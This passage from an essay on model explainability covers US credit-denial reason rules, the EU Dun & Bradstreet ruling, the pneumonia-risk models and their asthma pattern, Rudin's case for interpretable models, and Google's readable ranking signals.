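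FICO's competition tested explanations on data scientists. The judges considered how much an explanation helped an expert who could not see the model's prediction, and how long it took to read. The competition therefore did not meet the fourth check for applicants, whom the 1976 law was meant to serve.

### The CFPB's circulars

Lenders had begun to ask whether complex models changed the duty. Before issuing formal guidance, the CFPB had written in a blog post that the rules were flexible. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook, the agency noted that lenders could disclose a factor without explaining how it related to creditworthiness, and could give reasons not listed on the official sample forms. The same article describes how models that use other data, such as the money flowing through a bank account, might allow lenders to assess some of the adults without credit records. By the CFPB's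 estimate, about 26 million American adults had no record at the three national credit bureaus.

The CFPB took a firmer line on 26 May 2022. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, a lender must give accurate and specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify them. A lender that cannot identify the reasons therefore may not use the model for such decisions. A footnote in the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) in effect also requires post hoc explanations to be faithful to the model, though it does not use that word. Because these explanations only approximate the model, lenders must be able to check how accurate they are, which may not be possible with less interpretable models.

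The CFPB (2024) released the second circular, 2023-03, online on 19 September 2023 and printed it in the Federal Register the following April. Under the circular, lenders that use AI may not rely on the sample forms' checklist of common reasons when none of the listed reasons is accurate or specific enough. For example, if a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shops, a general phrase such as "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

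One of these forms shows how much the rules are still written for scorecards. In the CFPB's *Regulation B Sample Form* (2022), a letter for applicants refused on a score, the lender explains that its system "assigns a numerical value to the various items of information" in an application. This is true of Ben's scorecard but not of a network in which how much a high card balance lowers the score depends on how long the applicant has been in a job. A lender using such a network would have to rewrite that sentence as well as the reasons.

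The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency gave three reasons: it wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on firms, it was cutting back its own enforcement, and firms had no strong interest in keeping guidance that was generally not binding. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but said it would not enforce or rely on the documents during its review.

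The withdrawal left the duty in place. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out that no statute, regulation or official interpretation changed. The commentary still requires lenders to give the actual reasons, with no exception for reasons that are hard to find, so a court could reach the same conclusion as Circular 2022-03 without citing it. The withdrawal did remove an explicit statement to lenders that complexity is no excuse, and applicants lost a federal agency that intended to act on it. State authorities and other federal regulators share some of the CFPB's powers, as the withdrawal notice mentions.

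Other parts of the law have changed more. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even unintentionally. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The CFPB's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002* mentions no change to the notices that applicants receive. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations are challenging the rule in court (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026).

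The change matters for explanations because the Senate saw explanations as a way to support the ban on discrimination. Ben can learn from his letter that the lender used an improper factor against him, but only a comparison of many decisions can show that a permitted factor, such as time in the job, excludes one group far more often than another. On 1 May 2026 the CFPB also dropped reasons for refusal from the data it requires on small-business lending. Business owners can still obtain the reasons for their own refusals, but outsiders will find it harder to look for patterns in them.

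### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling in Europe

European law approaches the same problem through data protection. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged her not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment. She asked the agency how it had reached this result. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

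The court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not use either. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

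An explanation of that kind could be that Ben would have reached 125 points with card balances under 30% of his limits and no late payments in the last two years. The American letter would only have to include "time in current job" and "card balances" as reasons. However, American lenders must send their notice within 30 days of a completed application, with either the reasons or an offer to provide them, while under the European right of access the customer has to know to ask for an explanation.

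The court also ruled that a trade secret does not automatically defeat the request. If the agency believes an explanation would expose one, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. The Wisconsin judges in Loomis had let Northpointe keep its weights secret from everyone, including themselves. The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for credit scoring.

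### Reasons that are true but of little use

A faithful reason can still be one that the applicant cannot act on. Ben's largest shortfall near the pass mark was his time in the job, which he can only wait to increase. Fully correcting either of the two reasons in his letter would not be enough for him to pass. Paying his cards down to below 30% would add 35 points, as would reaching more than five years in the job, but either change alone would bring him only to 115. He could pass much sooner by paying down his cards and then waiting until his one late payment is more than two years old. The letter left out the late payment because it lost him so few points.

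The official methods rank the causes of a past decision. Finding an easy way to change the next one is a separate problem, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that Shapley values can be of no help in solving it.

Telling Ben which changes would get him approved also has problems. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that such advice assumes that a change in a number corresponds to a clear action, and that the model will stay the same while the person acts. Ben might move to a better-paid job to pay off his cards, but this would reset his time in the job, the factor on which he was already weakest. Or he might follow the advice for a year and find that the lender has retrained its model.

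In October 2020 the CFPB held an online event at which teams from the financial industry tried to improve the notices sent to refused applicants. Consumer Compliance Outlook reports that some teams proposed telling applicants how to improve their chances, while others suggested chatbots or personalised videos. The rules still do not require lenders to test whether applicants understand the notices or can act on them.

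But it would be a mistake to let lenders replace true reasons with helpful ones. A lender that told Ben only about his cards would give him something to work on but hide the factor that had counted most against him. Some reasons are also useful to people other than the applicant. In *Credit Scoring Systems* (1982), the marketing scholar Noel Capon attacked scorecards as brute-force empiricism, because their builders would include any factor that predicted repayment without asking why it did. An applicant may not know what to do about "age of automobile", but a regulator or journalist who reads it can ask whether lenders should use that factor at all.

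## The pneumonia model that hospitals did not use

American lenders had to give reasons from the late 1970s, but no such law applied to programs that advised doctors or scientists. Researchers in those fields who wanted a readable model wanted it for its own sake. Donald Michie, of the Machine Intelligence Research Unit in Edinburgh, wrote in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (1982) that learning should make a machine's information more accurate, more plentiful, or cheaper or faster to deliver, and named intelligibility to the user as a further goal.

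### Michie's criteria, decision trees and additive models

Michie saw that people and machines may hold the same knowledge in forms that do not match. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) credits him with the earliest known statement of this problem. He called the range of forms that people can use the "human window". A table of a million chess positions, for example, is too large for anyone to memorise. In 1988 he proposed three criteria for machine learning, which *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) restates:

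- Weak: the program's predictions improve as it gets more data.
- Strong: the program also puts what it has learned into symbols, such as rules.
- Ultra-strong: the program also teaches its result to a person, who then does better than someone who has studied only the training data.

A neural network meets the weak criterion. The ultra-strong criterion requires a test on readers, as does the last of the four checks on intent. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Stephen Muggleton and colleagues were the first to show a program meeting it. In 2018 they published a measure of comprehensibility, quoted in *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020). People briefly study a learned rule, then use it to classify new cases without looking at it again. The rule's comprehensibility is their average accuracy. If people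 who have read Bank A's loan rules correctly classify 17 of 20 new applicants on average, the rules' comprehensibility is 0.85.

Decision trees meet the strong criterion. To build one from loan records, a program tries every available yes-or-no question about an applicant and keeps the one that best separates those who repaid from those who defaulted. It then repeats the process within the "yes" group and the "no" group. Leo Breiman and three colleagues published the best-known version, CART, in 1984. Because the program chooses each question without testing how it affects later ones, it may produce a tree with 200 conditions when five would have been as accurate, and few people can follow a tree of that size.

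Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani developed generalized additive models at Stanford in the late 1980s. The prediction is a sum of curves, one for each input:

y = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A credit scorecard is a model of this kind in which every curve is made of flat steps. Hastie and Tibshirani's method fits the curves to the data, and a reader can look at each one separately. Trees and additive models also had statistical advantages, so their form is weaker evidence than Michie's words that designers intended their systems to be explainable.

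### The study of pneumonia patients

In the mid-1990s a group at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tried to predict which pneumonia patients could safely recover at home. Hospital care cost at least about 18 times as much as home care, and many patients would have been more comfortable at home. The group included Bruce Buchanan, formerly of the MYCIN project. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues wrote in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995) that the ideal model would need only a few facts about a patient and be simple enough for a physician to work out on paper.

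The group used two sets of records. The first set covered 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, with 46 facts about each, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. About 11% died in hospital. The second set covered 2,287 patients in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, Nova Scotia, between 1991 and 1994, and included people treated at home. The models predicted whether these patients would have a "dire outcome", meaning death within 30 days, intensive care for certain emergencies, or a severe complication.

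The group compared models on the second set by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of dire cases that a model catches against the share of other patients it wrongly flags, as the threshold for raising an alarm is lowered. The AUC is also the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had a dire outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. For example, if two patients who died had predicted risks of 30% and 10%, and three who lived had 20%, 5% and 2%, the model orders five of the six possible pairs correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

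Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, reported these results on 686 test patients from the second set:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Neural network trained on related outcomes as well | 0.863 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.854 |
| Simple Bayes (treats each finding as separate evidence) | 0.854 |
| Learned rules | 0.851 |
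| Logistic regression | 0.774 |

During training, the best network also learned to predict things like the length and cost of the hospital stay. Nobody knows these when a patient arrives, but learning to predict them helped the network distinguish degrees of risk. The final model averaged ten networks with 15,104 weights each.

People who retell the study usually quote scores of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression, which exaggerates how much performance a readable model loses. The 35 learned rules scored within 0.012 of the network, and the difference was not statistically significant. Logistic regression had scored 0.828 when trained on fewer cases, and Cooper and colleagues suspected that the way they chose its variables had caused the drop to 0.77.

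On the larger set of records, the network's lead over logistic regression was only about 0.02. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used a measure closer to the doctors' decision. They used each of eight models to select the patients most likely to survive, then counted how many of those patients died. When any of the models selected about 30% of patients, fewer than 1.5% of those selected died. For any share from 10% to 60%, the eight models' death rates among the selected patients were within one percentage point of each other, even though one model had ten adjustable numbers and the network had about 600. To prove that another model differed from logistic regression, the group would have needed between 27,000 and 2.6 million test patients, depending on the model and the share selected.

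### The asthma rule

The rule-learning program worked through the records and kept if-then rules that were right often enough. Like MYCIN's rules, each had a certainty factor, but the program calculated it from the data instead of using a doctor's estimate. A rule that was right for 89 patients and wrong for 9 had a certainty factor of (89 + 1) ÷ (98 + 2) = 0.9. When rules disagreed about a patient, the program added up the certainty factors for each prediction. Its models averaged 204 rules on the larger data set, so a doctor could read any single rule but could hardly follow how the rules combined to produce a prediction.

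The program learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the group took the rule to the doctors at its next meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals then admit them at once, often to intensive care, and the treatment works so well that they die less often than other patients.

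In a hypothetical example, 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive treatment, 20% would die at home, and 11% of all other patients die. The hospital's records contain the 5% and the 11%, so a model trained on them rates asthmatics as lower-risk, which is correct for patients who get the hospital's treatment. But a doctor deciding whether to send an asthmatic home needs the 20%, which is not in the records. A high AUC doesn't rule out this problem, because the test patients came from the same hospitals and had the same treatment, so rating asthmatics as low-risk makes the model more accurate on the test.

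Cooper and colleagues had acknowledged in 1997 that their method required an assumption of this kind: that a hospital patient with a very low risk of death would also have a very low risk at home. The estimate of the network's benefits depended on the same assumption. In the 2005 analysis, the network would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home, of whom five had a dire outcome. The doctors had sent 280 home, also with five dire outcomes. On those figures, the network could have saved American hospitals about $1.5 billion a year. However, doctors had admitted 132 of the 394, and nobody knew how those patients would have done without hospital care.

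The group decided not to try the network on patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the group could have dealt with the asthma pattern by retraining the network without asthmatic patients or relabelling them as high-risk, but it worried that the network might have learned similar patterns that the rules had missed. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, may also get especially intensive treatment, and a network that had learned this from the records would recommend sending them home. The group chose logistic regression for the planned clinical trial. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but it stored the pattern as a single negative weight, which a person could change to zero or a positive number.

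The group inferred from the rules that the network had learned the asthma pattern. They could have checked this by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in some patients' records and seeing whether the predicted risk fell. Such a test works for any pattern that someone already suspects, but it does little to reveal unsuspected ones, which were the reason the group withheld the network.

The account of the decision comes from Caruana, who helped build the networks and described it some twenty years later. Cooper and colleagues did not mention the asthma rule in their 1997 or 2005 reports, and the 2005 report still recommended seeking the highest possible predictive performance. But the 1997 report called the network's black-box nature a weakness, because people could not easily inspect what it had learned or add medical knowledge to it. Together with the 1995 wish for a model on paper, this shows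 that at least part of the group cared about readability at the time. If Caruana's account is right, the group also passes the third check, because it gave up its most accurate model.

Doctors did adopt a readable model, the Pneumonia Severity Index. Michael Fine, the group's pneumonia specialist, published it with other researchers in 1997. It is based on logistic regression and uses 20 facts about the patient.

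### The additive model of 2015

Caruana later returned to the 14,199 records with a new kind of additive model. For a patient with probability p of dying, it computes

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of death. β₀ is a baseline of about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk. The first sum has one curve for each of the 46 facts. The second covers pairs of facts whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, and a reader sees each pair as a coloured map. The program fits the single curves first, ranks all 1,035 possible pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain, and keeps only the useful ones, in this case ten. One of these pairs is age and cancer. Risk rises with age in patients without cancer, but among cancer patients the youngest have the highest risk.

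A reader can add up a prediction by hand. An age of 86 adds about 0.35 to the baseline of −2.2, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If every other term is zero, the total is −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, a risk of 30%. If the patient also has asthma, with a term of −0.3 (an invented value), the risk falls to 24%. A doctor who sees from the graph that asthma lowers the predicted risk can delete the term, which returns the risk to 30%, or change it to +0.3, which raises the risk to 37%. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not shift the predictions as a whole.

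Editing the model repairs a known fault, but the new value has to come from medical judgement, because it isn't in the records and a trial that sent asthmatics home to measure their risk would be unethical. Caruana also warns against leaving asthma out of the data from the start, because a model could then learn part of the pattern from related facts such as wheezing, where nobody would think to look for it. The unedited model is still right for some uses. For example, an insurer forecasting deaths under current treatment should keep the term that lowers predicted risk for asthmatics.

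The graphs also showed patterns that the group had missed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk, probably for the same reason as asthma. The heart-rate graph was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patient had a recorded value in that range. The people who compiled the database had entered every normal or missing value as zero, and 91% of patients had a zero.

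Caruana and colleagues also tried the method on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They trained it on 195,901 patients with 3,956 facts about each. The AUCs were:

| Model | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, single curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
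| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The additive model with pairs was as accurate as the black boxes, or nearly so. The comparison did not include a new neural network, though Caruana says the additive model matched the best ones from the 1990s. The readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, too many to read through, so the researchers sorted them by their effect on a given patient's predicted risk. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission, the top six terms were all drugs, mostly for chemotherapy or to suppress the immune system. A doctor could infer from these that the patient had a cancer that was responding badly to treatment. The researchers did not report testing whether doctors who saw such graphs would find the faults in them.

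### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University whose team built the transparent credit model for FICO's competition, concluded from cases like this that accuracy and interpretability do not necessarily conflict. She calls the idea that they must a myth in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Her claim is about structured data, such as tables with columns for age or blood pressure. She finds that complex and simple methods usually do about equally well on such data once someone has prepared it properly. DARPA had announced its explainable AI programme with a chart in which accuracy fell as explainability rose, but the axes had no units and the chart was not based on data.

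Being able to read a model can help researchers make it more accurate. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Accuracy improved more when the researchers read a model, noticed something wrong in the data, corrected it and trained again.

Rudin also gives a reason why simple, accurate models should be common. When data is limited, many different models fit it about equally well. If this set of models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. This is a conjecture, but it fits well with the 1997 pneumonia comparison, in which eight very different models had almost the same error rates.

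Rudin also argues against relying on post hoc explanations. A surrogate that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, Rudin reasons, so a surrogate used only to explain the black box must be wrong somewhere, and a user cannot tell where. Even a surrogate that always gives the same answers may base them on different facts, as a journalists' model of COMPAS may have done when it used race. Saliency maps, which are used to explain image recognition, show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky produced much the same map for "husky" as for "flute".

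This argument is convincing for surrogate models, but it does not show that every post hoc statement is false. "Your card balances lowered your score more than anything else" can be true, as long as the comparison is stated, even though it leaves out most of the credit model. Rudin would call such statements summaries of predictions instead of explanations, which would at least stop readers from mistaking them for descriptions of how the model works.

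### Images, costs and readers

Rudin accepts that deep networks have a large advantage on images. As a partial answer, Rudin's colleagues built a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow, and adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the networks it was derived from. A person can see which parts it matched, but the network learned how to measure their similarity.

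The argument from the pneumonia data depends on work that people did before the models received the data. Seven of the 46 facts came from chest X-rays, but someone had already examined the X-rays and answered questions such as whether there was fluid around the lung. A system that starts from the X-rays themselves, or from doctors' notes, has to make those judgements too. If its answers were then fed into an additive model, only the additive model's part of the calculation would be readable.

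Building a readable model can also be harder. Rudin's group wrote CORELS, a program that searches for the best short list of if-then rules by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must reduce error by at least one percentage point to be included. Checking every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, so the program uses theorems to rule out most of them without checking them. It solved one criminal-justice dataset in under a minute, but larger problems remain difficult. Many organisations also lack staff who can do this work. Rudin answers that in high-stakes decisions, analysts' time costs less than a flawed model. That is true for society, but a company that sells the model may not have to pay for its mistakes.

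People can misjudge even a simple model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Those who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But they were worse at noticing when its estimate was badly wrong, apparently because they had too much information to take in. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues tested Michie's strictest criterion on people learning simple two-player games. A machine-learned theory helped them if it was simple enough for people to take in and apply. Otherwise, they did significantly worse than people who had learned without help.

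Additive models can also mislead. Part of the effect of age can appear either in the age curve or in the map for age and cancer without changing the predictions. Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, shows that one can move the whole effect from one graph to the other. Two doctors could therefore see different age curves from models that make the same prediction for every patient. Readers are also tempted to interpret the curves as causal. The pneumonia model's age curve jumps at about 67, which might reflect retirement, a change of insurance, or an accident of the data.

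### Recent comparisons on tables

Recent benchmarks support part of Rudin's claim about accuracy. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 training runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on such data.

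Black boxes have improved since Rudin wrote, however. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Noah Hollmann and colleagues (2025) presented TabPFN, a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables. It predicts the missing answers in a new table directly, without the usual separate training. It beat all earlier methods by a wide margin on datasets of up to 10,000 cases, and the 9,847 pneumonia patients used for training would just fit within that limit. Nick Erickson and colleagues (2025) found in *TabArena*, a benchmark they keep updating, that such models do best on smaller datasets and that boosted trees remain strong. Combinations of different models did better still, but they are harder to understand than any single model in them.

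The most accurate model for tabular data is now often one that people cannot interpret, though its accuracy advantage over an interpretable model may be too small to matter for a given decision. The benchmarks used to compare these models test them on held-out cases from the same source as the training data, so a model that rated asthmatics as safe to send home would lose no points for it.

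## Google Search and ranking signals that engineers can read

Google's search engineers also had doubts about models that do well on tests. In 2008 Google still ranked web pages with a formula that its engineers had tuned by hand. The formula combined about 200 signals, numbers that describe a page or how well it fits a search. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, told the blogger Anand Rajaraman that the company's best machine-learned ranker was by then as good as the formula, and sometimes better, on Google's own measures of quality, but that Google had kept the formula (*Machines versus humans at Google*, a 2008 blog post).

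Norvig suggested two reasons. One was hubris, since the experts who made the formula believed they could beat a learned model. The other was the search team's fear that a learned model might make catastrophic errors on searches unlike those in its training data, where they expected the formula to work better. According to KDnuggets' *New Poll* (2008), Google ran the learned model in parallel and got very similar results, but did not fully trust it.

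The account is second-hand, and its reasons do not include readability. The fear of unfamiliar searches is closely related to readability, though, because an engineer can work out in advance how a readable formula will handle a search nobody has tried.

Amit Singhal, who led Google Search until February 2016, objected to machine learning because it is hard to say why it ranks one result above another, according to Edmond Lau, a former member of the search team quoted in *AI Is Transforming Google Search. The Rest of the Web Is Next* (2016). Another former employee recalled in the same article that Google's advertising team had adopted neural networks while the search team held back. The search team therefore probably could have used them earlier.

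Pandu Nayak, a senior search executive, gave a similar reason under oath in October 2023, in the antitrust case that the US government and many states had brought against Google. In the morning transcript (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2023), he describes a "deeply philosophical position" that engineers must understand their systems in detail. Results regularly went wrong, and the engineers wanted to know which part of the system had caused the failure. In those years they let machine learning set some of the numbers in their functions, but only where they could still understand the result.

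### RankBrain and its limits

The policy changed in 2015 with RankBrain, a neural network that scores how relevant a page is to a search. Claims Journal's *Google Turns Web Search Over to Artificial Intelligence Machines* (2015) reports that about five engineers began the work, which took a year, and that dozens of people joined after Singhal approved a full launch. He remained hesitant about using machine learning more widely because it could be unpredictable and lacked transparency, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *After losing a pioneering leader, where is Google's AI search going?*

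Nayak testified that RankBrain improved search more than any other single launch he could remember. If so, the old policy had probably reduced search quality somewhat, which counts towards the third check on intent. The reduction may not have lasted long, since Google built its first large neural-network system only in 2011.

Google used RankBrain for only part of its ranking. The search engine first finds tens of thousands of matching pages, then uses its traditional signals to cut them to several hundred. In the afternoon session of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), Nayak agreed that RankBrain adjusted the scores of only the top 20 or 30. This was partly because RankBrain was expensive to run, so the limit is weak evidence that Google wanted a ranking its engineers could read.

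Better evidence comes from before the case. In March 2017 Gary Illyes of Google told a conference that machine learning would not take over most of the ranking because it was too hard to debug, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2017) reported. In an internal presentation from 2019, which the government's lawyer showed Nayak, Google staff said they were not turning ranking over entirely to deep learning (neural networks with many layers) because it was "still a black box". They used the networks' outputs as extra signals in a ranking function that engineers could still follow.

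### Curves, thresholds and sums

The fullest public description of that function comes from notes of two calls with Google engineers in early 2025, which became exhibits in the case. In one call, Hyung-Jin Kim, who had started Google's page quality team about 17 years earlier, said that engineers had hand-crafted almost every signal except RankBrain and a later network called DeepRank. They did this, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's copy of *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), so that "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix". Kim contrasted this with Microsoft, Google's main rival in search, whose complex machine-learned functions he considered hard to repair.

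To make a "hand-crafted" signal, an engineer chooses the shape of a curve, such as a sigmoid, which is S-shaped with flat ends and a steep middle. The engineer then looks for the threshold, the point where the steep part should lie. Occasionally someone picks the threshold by looking at the data, but for most signals a regression fits the curve to data such as the text of pages, users' clicks and the judgements of paid raters.

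Suppose raters approve 27% of the pages that score 4 on some raw measure of quality, 50% of those that score 5, and 73% of those that score 6. The curve

share approved = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(q − 5))

passes through all three points, so the regression would put the threshold at 5. A regression of this kind is itself a simple form of machine learning. The signal stays readable because a person has chosen the curve and knows what its one number means.

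In the other call, Nayak explained the next stage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's copy of *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). Google combines more than 100 raw signals into top-level signals such as quality. To compute a top-level signal, the program takes the logarithm of each raw signal, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. Each signal's effect is also monotonic, so increasing the signal always pushes the ranking in the same direction. Equifax also imposed monotonicity on its credit-scoring network.

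### Two pages about garlic

In a hypothetical search for "when to plant garlic", the top result could be either a gardening society's guide or a page from a content farm. Kim recalled that content farms paid students 50 cents an article and had them write thousands on each topic.

Kim named three basic raw signals that help to measure topicality, or how well a page fits the search. They are links from other pages, words on the page, and clicks, including how long users stay before they return to the results. Suppose Google combines them as

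topicality = log₂(links) + ½ × log₂(matching words) + log₂(long visits)

With base-2 logarithms, each doubling of a page's links adds one point, whether from 8 to 16 or from 1,000 to 2,000, so each additional link adds less than the one before.

For quality, suppose Google uses a sigmoid with a maximum of 6 points and a threshold of 2, which it fitted before content farms were common:

quality = 6 ÷ (1 + e^−(q − 2))

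The final score in this example is topicality plus quality. The public copy of the notes has redactions where it covers how Google itself combines its signals.

Nayak demonstrated an internal debugging screen during his call. He searched for "james allan umass", and a table appeared with the ten main results, each one's score on every top-level signal, and its total. He could also select any two results and compare them signal by signal. For the garlic pages, such a comparison might look like this:

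| Signal | Society's guide | Content-farm article | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links (8 and 64) | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| Matching words (4 and 16) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Long visits (64 and 16) | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| Quality (q = 7 and q = 4) | 6.0 | 5.3 | +0.7 |
| Total | 16.0 | 17.3 | −1.3 |

The article wins by 1.3 points. An engineer can see that users stay longer on the guide, that the article scores higher on links, and that the two pages have nearly the same quality score because both are well above the threshold of 2, where the curve is flat. If engineers raise the threshold to 5 after new ratings, the guide's quality score falls to 5.3 and the article's to 1.6. The guide then wins by 15.3 to 13.6. A page with a q of 9 loses only 0.1 points, so the fix barely affects the best pages.

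Doctors could make the same kind of repair to the asthma term in Caruana's pneumonia model. The ranking is also easier to explain than Ben's credit refusal, where the principal reason depended on which applicants the lender compared him with. The engineer compares one page with another, and the differences add up exactly to the gap between their scores.

The screen shows why one page ranked above another, but not whether the new threshold makes other searches worse. To check this, Google runs a proposed change on a large set of searches, typically about 15,000 according to Nayak, and has raters judge any results they have not seen before.

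Nayak described a real fault of this kind in an early signal that compared how often Google had shown a link with how often people had clicked it. Links in first place attract clicks because they are first, so the signal helped to keep them there. Suppose a typical first link gets 40 clicks per 100 showings and a typical second link gets 15. If the first link for some search gets 30 and the second gets 20, the first is doing worse than usual for its position and the second better, but the raw signal still ranks the first higher. A Google engineer developed a version that took position into account.

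### Splitting DeepRank into parts

DeepRank applies BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018, to handle phrasing that the older signals missed. For the search "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy", Google used to return a page about filling prescriptions. With DeepRank, it returned one about whether a friend or relative may collect them.

Engineers could see that DeepRank worked, but they could not see how it worked. At the trial, the government's lawyer asked Nayak whether DeepRank had learned about the world or only about language. Nayak thought it had learned something of both, but said he would be "hard-pressed" to give a crisp statement.

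According to the notes of his 2025 call, Google later found that it could decompose DeepRank's signals into ones resembling the traditional signals, and that the two kinds worked better together. Kim mentioned eDeepRank, a system meant to make language-model signals more transparent in this way, but he knew little about its details. Neither set of notes describes the method.

Suppose DeepRank gives the garlic guide a single score of 8. An engineer who thinks the score is too high can only reduce DeepRank's influence on every page. If DeepRank instead gives the guide 5 for fit with the search and 3 for quality, the engineer can compare each score with the matching hand-made signal. The engineer can also change the weight of one score without changing the weight of the other.

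Nayak's remark about combining these parts implies that Google ranks pages with them. If so, they are not a post hoc explanation, because they help produce the result. The decomposition makes DeepRank's effect on the ranking easier to follow, but a neural network still produces each part, and the engineer cannot see why it gave the guide 5 for fit instead of 3. The decomposition was a design choice made for readability, which satisfies the second check, and by Nayak's account it did not make the results worse.

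### Notes from a lawsuit

The two calls were part of Google's defence. The court had ruled in 2024 that Google was an illegal monopolist, but had not yet decided what the company must do about it. The plaintiffs wanted Google to share search data with rivals. Google's lawyers were on both calls, and so was James Allan, the computer scientist who testified as Google's expert. The notes repeatedly describe parts of the design as hard to develop but easy to copy from the data that Google might have to share.

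Google thus had a reason to stress the work its engineers had put into the signals. In September 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) refused to make Google share signals that came mainly from engineering and were only distantly connected to users' data. Judge Amit Mehta compared a top-level signal to the capstone of a pyramid, with layers of simpler signals beneath it. He concluded that the use of some click data in the lowest layers did not entitle rivals to the top-level signal.

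Illyes's remark and the 2019 presentation both came before the case and support the claim that Google wanted readable signals, so that claim does not depend on these notes. Kim's phrase "almost every signal" calls for more caution, because Nayak's notes list a third neural network, RankEmbed, among Google's primary signals, and a count of signals does not show how much each one matters. Three opaque signals could affect the top results more than a hundred readable ones. Kim also called readability a big advantage over Bing, but Google had far more user data too, and nobody has separated the two effects.

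The claim that the design would be easy to copy has less support. In their brief, the U.S. Department of Justice and the states called Google's concerns about its intellectual property exaggerated. Mehta refused to order Google to share its quality and popularity signals, but he did so on other grounds and did not decide whether sharing them would let competitors copy the design. He did order Google to share some of its records of searches and clicks. Kim had said such records would make it easy for competitors to work out the main components of the score, but Mehta found that sharing them posed no threat of revealing the "blueprints" of Google's search technology.

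### Readable inside, secret outside

The debugging screen is internal, so the gardening society cannot see that its shortage of links lowered its guide's score by three points. Manber, then the vice-president in charge of ranking, wrote in *Introduction to Google Search Quality* (2008) that the public knew little about ranking "by design", and gave competition and abuse as the reasons. David Beer looked for deliberate opacity among the pioneers of neural networks. Manber's statement is a clearer example of it, although Google's own engineers could read the system he described.

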